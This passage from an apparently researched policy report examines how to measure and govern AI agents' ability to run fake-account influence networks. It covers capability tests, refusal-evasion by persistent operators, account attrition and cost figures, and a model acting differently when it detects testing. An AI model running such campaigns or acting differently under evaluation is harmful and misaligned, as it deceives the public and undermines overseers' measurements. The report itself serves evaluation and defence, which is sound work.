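Researchers would also need to ask people their opinions before exposure and again weeks later. This is straightforward in the laboratory. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 127 people rated their views from −50 to +50 before and after each of four rounds of chat with three AI agents. On a real platform, researchers would have to survey users and match each user's answers to what that user had seen.

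Detecting small effects requires large samples. A simple survey needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 51% support at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference requires about 1,600 per group. Researchers need even more people if they randomize whole communities, which they may have to do because people who see a post can pass its message to neighbors who haven't seen it.

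Consent is the hardest part, but researchers can get it even if the study involves deception. Yan and colleagues recruited people who agreed to take part in research, didn't tell them that some teammates were AI, and explained everything afterwards. Researchers could run a community of volunteers in the same way for several months. Volunteers might behave more cautiously than ordinary users, but researchers would not have to experiment on a community that had banned it. To learn what agents add, researchers would have to show some of the volunteers posts by human operators instead.

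### Influence without a breakout

Looking for visible breakouts could miss slower influence, such as a small-scale version of the "synthetic consensus" that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. If fake accounts repeat an opinion every day in one small group, members may come to think it is common and adopt it, or stop arguing against it.

The Zurich experiment supports part of this argument. Nothing the accounts wrote needed to spread outside one Reddit community, so the experiment would belong in Category One, but dozens of people said the comments had changed their minds. However, the accounts persuaded individuals with arguments and did not try to make a view look popular.

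False consensus would be easiest to create in small groups. If 20 people in a discussion are evenly divided and five agents join one side, that side grows from 50% to 60%. In a discussion with 2,000 people, the same five agents would raise it only to 50.1%. A network that wanted to exploit this would spread its accounts over many small groups, but members of small groups are also the most likely to know one another and ask who the newcomer is.

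Operators have tried to manufacture agreement. The Telegram accounts in occupied Ukraine posted more than 316,000 comments, according to the Atlantic Council's *Digital occupation* (2025). The researchers concluded that the aim was to create "an artificial consensus in favour of Russia", but they also found that the short-lived bots "did not engage in actual discussion", as BSS's *Pro-Russian bots target Ukrainians under occupation* reports. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, fake Ukrainians do hold debates, with replies on both sides, according to The Moscow Times' *Online, Russia Invents Ukrainians Who Cheer On Its Occupation* (2025). These reports don't measure whether residents came to believe that their neighbors supported Russia.

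The closest experimental evidence comes from a non-political game. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, repeatedly paired players at random and had them describe the same abstract shape. After each of 40 rounds, players saw their partner's description and how similar it was to their own. When one in eight players was an agent, the agents seemed to adapt to the humans more than the humans adapted to them, though this condition had only three agents.

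When agents made up a third of the group, the humans moved further toward the agents' way of describing the shape, but agreement across the whole group was 23% lower than in all-human groups. Everyone settled firmly on the agents' description only when agents made up three-quarters of the group. People at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, then gradually gave in to pressure to conform.

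This supports the idea that a persistent bloc can shift a group's norms, but the bloc in the game had to be large, and a medium-sized one produced confusion. The game also gave people a reason to match their partners, whereas someone in a political argument can just disagree. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports political shifts, including a 33% rise in opposition to capitalism, after researchers added 80 opposing agents to a simulation. However, the simulated population was made up of language models, which are unreliable stand-ins for people.

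The argument is plausible, but a lack of breakout can't count as evidence for it, because failed networks don't break out either. Researchers could test it by asking group members what they think and what share of the group they believe agrees with them. If agents changed only the second answer, they would have created a false consensus without persuading anyone. Researchers could then check whether people's own opinions shifted to match it or whether those in the real majority stopped speaking up.

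Influence of this kind could also fade as people learn to expect fake accounts. Three in five of the students whose discussions included no AI believed there was one, and people with that suspicion may discount a real consensus as well as a false one. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. A network could damage that trust without changing anyone's mind about politics.

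## How to measure the capability

Anthropic tests whether its models can run a whole influence campaign, and one of its recent models scored close to the maximum. The test uses a simulated platform, so the score doesn't show that agents could run a network on Facebook or X. A better test would still score the whole campaign but add working defenses, real people and a count of how often a human had to intervene.

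### Anthropic's influence campaign test

The model gets tools for acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated platforms. Anthropic gives it one of two goals. In the voter suppression scenario, it fakes grassroots opinion to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the polarization scenario, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with messages tailored to each group. The model has to sustain the campaign for several weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit their activity.

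Anthropic runs the test on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. In the first version of the test, in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview met an average of 59.5% of the 70 success criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarization, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*.

In July, Anthropic made the test harder, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's test results.) The model now had to find a phone number and an email address to open an account. It could read replies to its posts, and in some runs the operator changed the campaign's objective partway through. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three operation sizes and scored each run out of 32. The table gives the median scores for the largest operations, including later results from Anthropic's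 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5.1 "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns." These assessments don't cover Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. Its November system card has its own section on influence campaigns (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

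Anthropic uses "Tier 2" for a model that can run deceptive operations end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Under this definition, a model that ran a network entirely by itself would still fall short of Tier 2 if it persuaded nobody. Anthropic did not decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached Tier 2, partly because the model scored so near the top that the test could no longer separate levels of ability. In addition, Claude played the people being targeted, and Anthropic can't measure the effects on relationships, trust and beliefs without human participants.

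The test covers obtaining accounts and recovering from bans, which the USC simulation and IO Factory both left out. It is therefore the best public evidence that one model can handle nearly all the stages in sequence. But the phone numbers were simulated, and Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts survived or how often the platform's defenses ended a campaign.

Anthropic's scoring also limits what the results show. Points from different parts of a campaign add up, so excellent posts can make up for poor account management, even though a real network with no accounts couldn't publish its posts. Mythos 5.1 lost only 2.5 of the 32 points for voter suppression, but whether that matters depends on which points it lost. The median can also hide failures. With eight runs, it is the average of the fourth and fifth best scores, so three runs could have failed completely without changing it.

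Anthropic reports no scores for a human team or a simple program on the same task, so we can't tell whether a competent contractor would score lower than 29.5, or how much of that score a scheduling script could get.

### Refusal, ability and persuasion

News reports about dangerous AI often combine results from three kinds of test. One measures whether a model refuses a task, another whether it can do the task when it doesn't refuse, and a third whether its text changes people's minds.

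| What the test measures | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 prompts that broke Anthropic's election rules | Whether the model could have done what the prompts asked |
| Ability | The helpful-only version scored 29.5 out of 32 for running a voter suppression campaign | Whether an operator could get a model that doesn't refuse, and whether real platforms would stop it |
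| Persuasion | In the UK AI Security Institute's study, models moved people's views about five points more than professionals did | Whether a model could get an account and find anyone to talk to |

Testing a released model can greatly understate its ability if researchers count refusals as failures. In the April test, the helpful-only Mythos Preview met more than half of the voter suppression criteria, while the fully trained version completed almost nothing because it refused from the start. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the model couldn't run a campaign.

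Outside testers may not know which model they have tested. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Most testers used the API, which lets software use the model directly, and there a flagged prompt produced a refusal. An outside group that tested Fable 5 on influence operations could therefore have measured the safeguards, Opus 4.8 or a mixture of the two.

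Refusal rates also depend on how hard the tester tries. Mythos 5.1's near-perfect score on election prompts came from single requests. In longer conversations, where the simulated user kept trying, it responded appropriately 90% of the time. In one, the user asked for a list of supporters with made-up identities and rephrased the request several times. The model kept declining, but in doing so described how to build one. The operator in Malaysia got around refusals with similar persistence.

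A separate Anthropic test gives agents that control a computer 112 harmful tasks, in areas that include spreading harmful content and "scaled abuse." Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of them, equivalent to 96 tasks. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded at the other 16. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, but that doesn't mean it is less capable than Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's summary of its safety results for GPT-6 Astra also focuses mainly on how the model responds to harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra acts more safely than an earlier model when someone asks it, as an agent, to help with fraud or plan a violent attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

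Tests of whether agents can run a network should measure what they can do without safeguards, because operators can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Refusals matter for deciding whether a particular company's product is safe to release. Developers should therefore report scores on the same tasks with and without refusal training. If a model scores 29 without it and 0 with it, only the refusals protect the public, whereas if the scores are 5 and 0, the refusals are hardly needed yet.

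Persuasion should be tested separately, but a persuasion test doesn't measure manipulation. An honest argument can also change someone's mind, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model is good at deceiving people.

### Why testing each stage separately isn't enough

Testing the eight stages one at a time and multiplying the success rates would take less effort than testing a whole campaign. If failures are independent, an agent with a 95% success rate at each stage would complete all eight 66% of the time, and one with a 99% rate would do so 92% of the time.

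Those results depend heavily on what happens after a failure and on whether failures have a common cause.

| Assumption | 95% per stage | 99% per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no retries | 66% | 92% |
| One retry per stage, independent of the first attempt | 98% | 99.9% |
| One retry per stage, but three in five failures have a cause that also defeats the retry | 78% | 95% |
| No retries, and failures at different stages always happen in the same runs | 95% | 99% |
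| No retries, and failures at different stages never happen in the same run | 60% | 92% |

Retries don't help when the cause of a failure persists, for example because the platform has blocked every number from the agent's supplier. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time and three in five failures are persistent, even unlimited retries would leave the success rate for the whole chain at about 78%. To get past that limit, the agent has to recognize why it failed and try something else. A test should therefore record whether a second attempt used a different method, as well as whether it worked.

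Shared causes have the opposite effect when they link different stages. If the agent misunderstands its goal in 5% of runs and then gets everything wrong, each stage has a 95% success rate and so does the whole campaign, because all the failures occur in the same runs. With eight stages that each succeed 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole chain could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, and only complete runs can show where in that range an agent falls.

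A more basic problem with the stage scores is that a researcher who tests content production will probably give the agent well-designed personas and healthy accounts. In a real campaign, the agent would have to work with whatever the earlier stages had produced, which might be 40 accounts with contradictory biographies. One solution is to save the state of the network at several points during complete campaigns and start the stage tests from there. Researchers would still need to run some complete campaigns to create the starting points, but they could then run many stage tests under realistic conditions without repeating the whole campaign each time.

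A few complete runs, even if all succeed, are weak evidence that an agent is highly reliable. An agent that succeeds 69% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 95%, researchers would need 59 successes without a failure.

### A test of the whole chain

Hacking researchers already have tests of this type. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. An equivalent test for influence operations would be harder to build, because the outcome depends on how people and a platform's investigators react over several weeks.

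A social media company would be the best host for the test, since it could run a closed copy of its service with its real defenses, including sign-up checks, device signals, behavioral detection and comparisons between accounts. Investigators would look for the network during the test and could change their methods, as they do on the real service. They shouldn't know whether agents, people or a script is running the network, or be certain that there is one to find. If they were certain, they might suspend far more innocent accounts than they would at work, which would make the defenses look stronger than they are.

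The copy also needs ordinary users, who should be people rather than language models. Models don't change their minds as people do, and in *TeleTwin* the artificial channels resembled one another so much that a good detector stopped working. Several hundred volunteers could use the site normally throughout the test, and archived posts from real users could make it busier. IO Factory, the simulator by Schroeder and his co-authors, could keep the records, because it logs which posts each user saw. It could also be used for cheap trial runs before any volunteers arrive.

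Testers should run each model both in a version without refusal training (a "helpful-only" version) and in its released form. If a helpful-only version isn't available, they can set an upper limit on ability by counting every refusal as a success, as OpenAI does in some of its dangerous-capability tests. That method works for a set of questions but not for a campaign, because the later stages need accounts and can't be tested if the model refuses to open them.

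Models may also notice that the platform is a copy. In 43% of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. In an influence test, an agent might hold back, or it might take risks that it would avoid if it thought the accounts were real. Testers could make some runs more realistic than others and publish the difference in results.

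Everyone in the test should get the same budget to cover the model, phone verifications, replacement accounts and any paid labor. Without a limit, an agent could succeed by opening so many accounts that some survive, and the result would mainly reflect how much the testers were willing to spend. Agents could buy verifications from an artificial market inside the test, with prices taken from the University of Cambridge's index and failure rates from its trials.

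An eight-week test would allow a month for warm-up and a month for the campaign. It has to run in real time because the volunteers' experience can't be sped up. The testers should plan some disruptions, including a change of objective like the one in Anthropic's test, a major news event that makes the message awkward, and a mass suspension of accounts.

Evaluators should log everything a person does for the agents, with the reason and the time it took. The log should separate decisions about the campaign from technical repairs, such as restarting a crashed server, because almost any software needs occasional repairs. In the last two weeks of the test, nobody should help the agents at all. If the network stops working then, the earlier help was necessary, even if there was little of it.

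The log needs detail because Anthropic's definition limits human oversight to 10% without specifying whether this means 10% of the steps, the decisions or the working hours. A person who chooses every target might make only 1% of a network's decisions, but those would be the most important ones.

**The comparisons.** The same task should go to four kinds of operator:

- Agents working alone.
- A human team without language models.
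- A human team that can use the same model as the agents.
- A simple script that opens accounts, posts prepared messages on a schedule and re-shares them.

If agents do no better than the script, their success comes from the platform's weak defenses rather than the model's intelligence. The gap between the two human teams measures uplift, which is how much more an operator achieves with the model than without it. Uplift could be large even if agents working alone fail. It may also be the more useful measure for the next few years, since most operators in the labs' reports were teams of people using a model. If agents working alone match the team that has the model, the people on that team are adding little.

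The testers should also decide in advance what would count as running the network. For example, an agent might pass if, after eight weeks, it has at least half of its target number of working accounts, has carried the campaign's message into at least ten volunteer groups, and has had no help with decisions. The exact numbers are debatable, but the testers should publish them before the first run. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biology tests lack a published threshold, so readers see the scores rise with each model but don't know what score would have changed the company's conclusion.

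### Losing and replacing accounts

Much of the work in running a network depends on how quickly the platform removes accounts. Suppose it removes a random 2% of the network's accounts each day. After 30 days, about 55% of the original accounts remain (0.98^30). An operator who wants to keep 1,000 accounts working has to add about 20 a day, or 600 a month. This is more than the 455 original accounts lost, because the platform removes some of the replacements too.

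Verifying 20 replacement accounts a day for a network of 1,000 would cost $2, at the worldwide average of ten cents per X or Instagram verification. Warm-up makes replacement much harder. If each new account needs 30 days of ordinary activity before it joins the campaign, and the platform removes these accounts at the same 2% daily rate as active ones, the operator has to start about 37 a day to have 20 ready a month later. At any time, 833 accounts would be warming up in addition to the 1,000 active ones.

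| Accounts removed each day | Share that survive 30 days | New accounts needed each day, without warm-up | New accounts needed each day, with a 30-day warm-up | Accounts in warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 10 | 14 | 352 |
| 2% | 55% | 20 | 37 | 833 |
| 5% | 21% | 50 | 233 | 3,660 |

When daily removals rise from 2% to 5%, the operator must start more than six times as many new accounts each day. A platform can make a network of this kind impractical without catching every fake account, as long as it catches most of them before they finish warming up. A test that reported only how many accounts an agent opened would not show the effect of these removals.

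Real losses are unlikely to be this regular. New accounts are probably at greater risk than old ones, so the testers should report survival by age. Losses may also come all at once. A network could average 2% a day by losing nothing for 29 days and then 600 of its 1,000 accounts on the thirtieth, when an investigator finds something those accounts share. An agent that could easily replace 20 accounts a day might never recover from that, particularly if the replacements shared the same weakness.

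### What to report

A single score would not be enough to measure this capability, because an agent might run a network cheaply but badly, or run it well only with a lot of help. The following measures would let readers compare agents with people and with one another. An account-month is one account used in the campaign for 30 days.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
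| Survival after 30 and 60 days | Share of accounts still working, by age and by whether the agent registered or bought them | How well the platform's defenses hold |
| Cost per surviving account-month | All spending, including on accounts that failed, divided by account-months | Whether the network is affordable |
| Human minutes per account-month | All human working time divided by account-months | How much labor remains |
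| Human decisions by type | A count of targets chosen, drafts approved, purchases arranged and failures diagnosed | Which stages still need a person |
| Longest period without help | Days between interventions | Whether the network can last unattended |
| Largest one-day loss | Accounts lost, and days until the network returned to its former size | Whether the accounts share a weakness |
| People reached | Volunteers who replied to the accounts or repeated the message | Whether anyone noticed |

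Cost per surviving account-month is the most useful of these to an outsider, because it reflects both the agent's efficiency and the platform's defenses. For example, suppose an agent checks each account 20 times a day, reading 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and writing 300 each time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, each account would cost $1.04 a day, or about $31 a month. Fable 5.2 is trained to refuse this work, so its price is only a guide to what a model of similar quality might cost. An open-weight model could be much cheaper.

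With 2% of accounts removed each day and a 30-day warm-up at the same level of activity, the operator pays for 1,833 accounts to keep 1,000 working. Each surviving account-month then costs about $57, or $145 if the platform removes 5% a day. In both cases, phone verifications are a very small part of the total. When an account is suspended, most of the operator's loss is the money spent on warming it up.

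An agent could distort this measure by keeping hundreds of idle accounts, which would lower its average cost because they are cheap and unlikely to attract attention. The measure should count only accounts that have recently acted for the campaign, for example by posting its message or answering a volunteer about it in the past week.

Human minutes per account-month can make a network look more autonomous than it is. If a person spends ten minutes a day choosing targets for 1,000 accounts, that comes to only 0.3 minutes per account-month, even if the network can't run without those choices. The figure is useful for estimating labor costs, but whether agents are in charge is better judged by how many decisions people make and what kind.

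### Cost, consent and teaching the skill

The full test would be expensive. At $1.04 per account per day, 1,000 accounts would use about $58,000 of tokens in eight weeks. The 59 runs needed to demonstrate 95% reliability would cost $3.4 million before paying for investigators, volunteers or human teams. With 100 accounts, each run would cost about $5,800, but a small network is harder to detect because it contains fewer similar accounts. A reasonable compromise would be a few large runs, more small ones, and many stage tests that start from states saved during those runs. This wouldn't prove that an agent is 95% reliable, but it could distinguish an agent that usually succeeds from one that usually needs rescuing.

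Human teams would be a large part of the cost. Five people working full time for eight weeks at $25 an hour would cost $40,000 per run, and they would learn from each run, so later runs would need new teams. Testers could reduce this cost by reusing the human results for several models, provided the platform's defenses hadn't changed much in between.

Using volunteers on a closed platform avoids the Zurich experiment's problem with consent. But Anthropic's two scenarios wouldn't be acceptable with human participants, because researchers would be trying to discourage them from voting or turn them against one another. Researchers could instead use an invented issue, such as a dispute over the site's own rules. That would make the test less realistic, because people hold political views more strongly than opinions about a website they recently joined. The test would therefore measure whether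 agents can operate a network and get people's attention, and political persuasion would have to be studied separately.

The test could also help people build the capability it measures. A platform with realistic defenses and an automatic score is very close to a training environment. A developer could let a model attempt the campaign thousands of times and reinforce whatever kept its accounts from being suspended. Developers could also train another model on transcripts of successful runs, even without the platform. The record of which actions led to suspensions would probably be the most dangerous material, since it would reveal how a real company's detection works.

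Security researchers have argued about similar problems for decades. Happe and colleagues describe a dispute between those who publish flaws in full to force a response and those who tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix. They also suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions review dangerous research before it starts. A review board would judge how much a new system might help attackers, and researchers would test the most dangerous systems only in isolated environments. Happe and colleagues note that the comparison with biology is imperfect because a laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas anyone can start using an off-the-shelf language model for very little money.

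Private disclosure to the platform would work for some findings from an influence test. If agents got past sign-up checks because the checks accepted a certain type of phone number, the platform could fix that before anyone published the result. Other findings have no quick fix. If personas won acceptance by patiently answering people whom everyone else ignored, the platform could hardly ban that behavior.

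Abandoning the test would do more to keep the public and the platforms' outside critics ignorant than to stop a well-funded operator. Operators can already experiment on live platforms and learn from every suspension, while the public and outside critics have no comparable source of information. The argument for running the test is weaker for small operators, who could learn things from a published transcript that they might never discover by themselves.

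The testers could publish the measures in the table, the pass mark and a general description of the defenses, and keep the prompts, agent software and transcripts private. The test environment should have no connection to the live platform, and developers should agree not to train models on it. Secrecy could let a company design an easy test or describe a failure as "inconclusive" without outsiders noticing. An independent evaluator should have access to the complete records, including the log of human interventions, and be free to publish its own conclusion about whether the agents ran the network by themselves.

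## Which safeguards should depend on the measurements

Testing whether agents can run a network does little good unless someone has decided what to do about the result. For some dangers, AI developers decide this in advance by setting a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or withhold a model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all have thresholds for biological weapons. None appears to have publicly committed to withholding a model if agents built on it could run a network of fake accounts.

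### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from late 2023, listed persuasion, a related ability, as one of four main risks, each rated from "low" to "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

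Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Propaganda does not easily meet the last condition, because it usually works slowly and platforms can remove the accounts that spread it. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion.

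OpenAI gives a fuller reason in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI names influence operations and election interference as examples of "harmful manipulation", but argues that monitoring after release often addresses these risks better than testing before release. The framework divides hacking ability into three tiers, the highest of which includes sustained attacks from start to finish without human help. It has no tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

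By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and it remains in the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts through its interactions with people, with severe harm as a likely result. To study this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to explicit steering by a model, less explicit steering or a comparison group without AI, and then measures their attitudes and behavior.

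That is a test of persuasion, so a model that could keep 1,000 ordinary-sounding accounts going for months might never reach the threshold. Google DeepMind could still release a model that did reach it. The company defines the added harm by comparison with a world without generative AI, but when deciding on a release, it can also consider whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. One outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

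Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for influence operations. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written mainly for California's law, covers harmful manipulation and sorts abilities into tiers. The "Tier 2" definition in Anthropic's influence tests, with its limit of 10% human oversight, probably comes from that framework. If so, Anthropic is the only one of these companies to have defined a level of ability for running influence operations autonomously.

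Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes much of the same ability, but as a form of fraud. One of its warning signs is AI that creates and manages tens of thousands of realistic accounts across platforms, gets past verification and needs little human guidance. The framework counts this only as a route to scams that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. None of its eight catastrophic outcomes is political, so it would cover agents that stole people's savings but not the same agents posing as voters. Meta limits the framework to harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy and leaves gradual ones to its other safety work.

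The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the companies' policies in November 2025. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists an August 2025 framework for xAI, the developer of Grok. That framework is too old to show how xAI would treat agent-run networks now.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence. Companies that sign its safety chapter must look for risks specific to their models and assess four named ones: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories must therefore examine influence operations, but the code doesn't define how much ability is too much. OpenAI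 and Anthropic both wrote compliance documents that cover manipulation, but only Anthropic's has tiers for it.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework for that law includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A network that slowly shifted opinion in a hundred towns would be very unlikely to meet either threshold.

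Other laws apply to operators and platforms. California's bot-disclosure law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity to influence a vote. It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. An operator who approved every post could argue that the accounts weren't bots, so the law might apply to a fully autonomous network but not to a supervised one that did the same harm. The law puts no duty on platforms, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large ones to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. Neither law is likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, but the EU law gives platforms a reason to look for that service's accounts.

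### Whether a test result should ever stop a release

The first argument for a release threshold is that a model's skill can be copied. An experienced human operator can run a limited number of personas, and training another operator takes time. If a model has the skill, every customer gets it on the day of release and can add a thousand personas just by spending more money.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for testing before release because a developer can't take them back. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, but that doesn't work for open-weight models, including those OpenAI has published itself, such as GPT-OSS. The developer of an open-weight model can act on what testing finds only before releasing it.

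Opponents can reply that the harm depends on platforms as much as on models, because faster removals can make a network impractical even if the model doesn't change. A test against Facebook's defenses might be a poor guide to how a network would fare against Telegram's, or against Facebook's a year later. This is a good reason to repeat the test, but developers accept the same uncertainty elsewhere. Google DeepMind has a threshold for hacking even though it expects automated defenses to improve.

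Ordinary marketing is a harder problem because it uses the same skills that a network of fake accounts needs. An agency may write in several voices, schedule posts, test different versions and answer strangers. The network is wrong because it hides who runs it, which has little to do with ability. Withholding a model because it has these skills would also deny them to shops, charities and honest candidates.

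Safeguards can sometimes distinguish harmful election requests from legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests in a test, 300 of each kind. Real operators are seldom as open about their aims as the harmful test requests were, so this is stronger evidence that refusals needn't block honest campaigners than that they stop influence operations.

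The strongest practical objection is that withholding one more model might achieve nothing, because capable open-weight models are already available and operators in Iran, China and Israel have reportedly used them. But if every developer reasons this way, no single release will ever seem dangerous, however great the total risk becomes. Anthropic's voluntary policy partly addresses this problem for the risks it covers. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic could apply the same rule to influence operations.

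Researchers can also test this claim. An existing open-weight model may write as well as a new one but fail to work out why its accounts keep disappearing. If the older model needs a person's help every day and the new one runs for a month without help, the new release adds a great deal.

Most known networks have reached few people, and Google DeepMind argues that very costly security is harder to justify when harms develop slowly and society has its own defenses. These are fair reasons to avoid drastic measures now. They are weaker close to an election, when a network needs to last only until voting day and a correction may come too late.

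A developer that hosts its model can monitor its use, tighten the safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary, so the ability to run a network is not by itself a good enough reason to withhold it. But a developer should not publish a model's parameters if agents built on it can run a network without help and clearly outperform agents built on the open-weight models that operators already have.

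### Refusals and monitoring at the lab

An AI lab can train its models to refuse to help run inauthentic networks, and it can look for and ban customers who run them. In April 2026 Anthropic simulated conversations in which a user tried to build an influence operation step by step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%. But an operator can keep trying. If Opus 4.7 had an independent 6% chance of failing in each conversation, 20 conversations would give a 71% chance of at least one failure. One failure might produce only a few usable posts, but an operator needs only a few good ways around the refusals.

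Monitoring makes repeated attempts riskier, because every refused request gives investigators a clue. The labs' reports show that monitoring catches some operations early, such as LKM's fake news sites, but they don't show how many it misses. A banned operator can also move to another company's model or an open-weight one, and OpenAI has found that threat actors rarely stay on one platform.

The drawback is that the lab, or its software, reads what customers write. OpenAI could read about an innocent company's personnel matters as easily as it could read Dark Clark's internal reports. A journalist who asks a model to explain how a troll farm works may look like someone building one. Dissidents who use a model to disguise their writing style must trust the lab with their drafts and perhaps their payment details.

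### Limits on agents' tools

Developers can also restrict what an agent does. For example, they might require it to get its user's approval before opening a social media account, and limit it to one new account a week. An operator who needed 37 new accounts a day, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-account network, would then need about 260 customer accounts with the developer. That is possible, since the one-man operation in Bangladesh had 29 Claude accounts, but it would give the developer much more to notice.

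There is little evidence yet about how well such limits work against influence operations. Meta already includes strict rate limits, identity controls and logging among the protections it would test for models with dangerous hacking skills.

The limits fail when the operator doesn't need the developer's tools. In Malaysia, for example, Claude wrote software for managing accounts. A cap on the number of accounts Claude could open would not have affected that software. Agents built on open-weight models have whatever tools their operators give them.

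The loss of privacy is small as long as the developer only counts accounts and doesn't ask whose they are. But social media managers would need exemptions, and the developer would have to verify their identities before granting any. If agents also had to identify themselves to websites, people who use one to run a legitimate anonymous account would reveal something about themselves with each post.

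### Verification and labels on platforms

Platforms can demand more proof when someone opens an account, repeat the check later and label accounts that seem to belong to a network. Stricter checks raise an operator's costs, but phone verification would add little to the cost of a network that runs on an expensive model. Verifying 37 accounts a day by phone would cost about $290 a month at the average American price and $5,500 at the Japanese one. Running that network on a model priced like Claude Fable 5.2 would already cost about $57,000 a month, so even Japanese prices would add only about a tenth. Verification costs would matter more to an operator with a cheap open-weight model.

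Schroeder and colleagues favor passkeys (login credentials stored on a device), small subscription fees, and periodic re-verification, which is meant to catch hijacked accounts. Re-verification might also have caught some of the accounts IntelEye bought, if the sellers were no longer available to confirm their identities.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them. If the scoring happened on the user's own device, nobody else would learn what the user read. Accurate labeling is difficult, though. When the campaign in *TeleTwin* was quiet, even the best detector flagged more real channels than fake ones. A swarm could make this worse by reporting its opponents as fake.

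Platforms may not look very hard for fake accounts, because those accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues suggest publishing audited figures for bot traffic and excluding rule-breaking platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers to punish platforms selectively.

Phone and identity checks also create a record linking a person to an account. The record may deter bots, but it endangers activists and whistleblowers who can speak safely only if they are anonymous.

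### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood scheme gives people a credential showing that its holder is human. In the most private designs, an issuer checks each person once, and the platform sees only a cryptographic proof. Someone could then post anonymously but couldn't open a thousand accounts. This would fix a weakness of phone checks, which let one operator buy as many verifications as they need.

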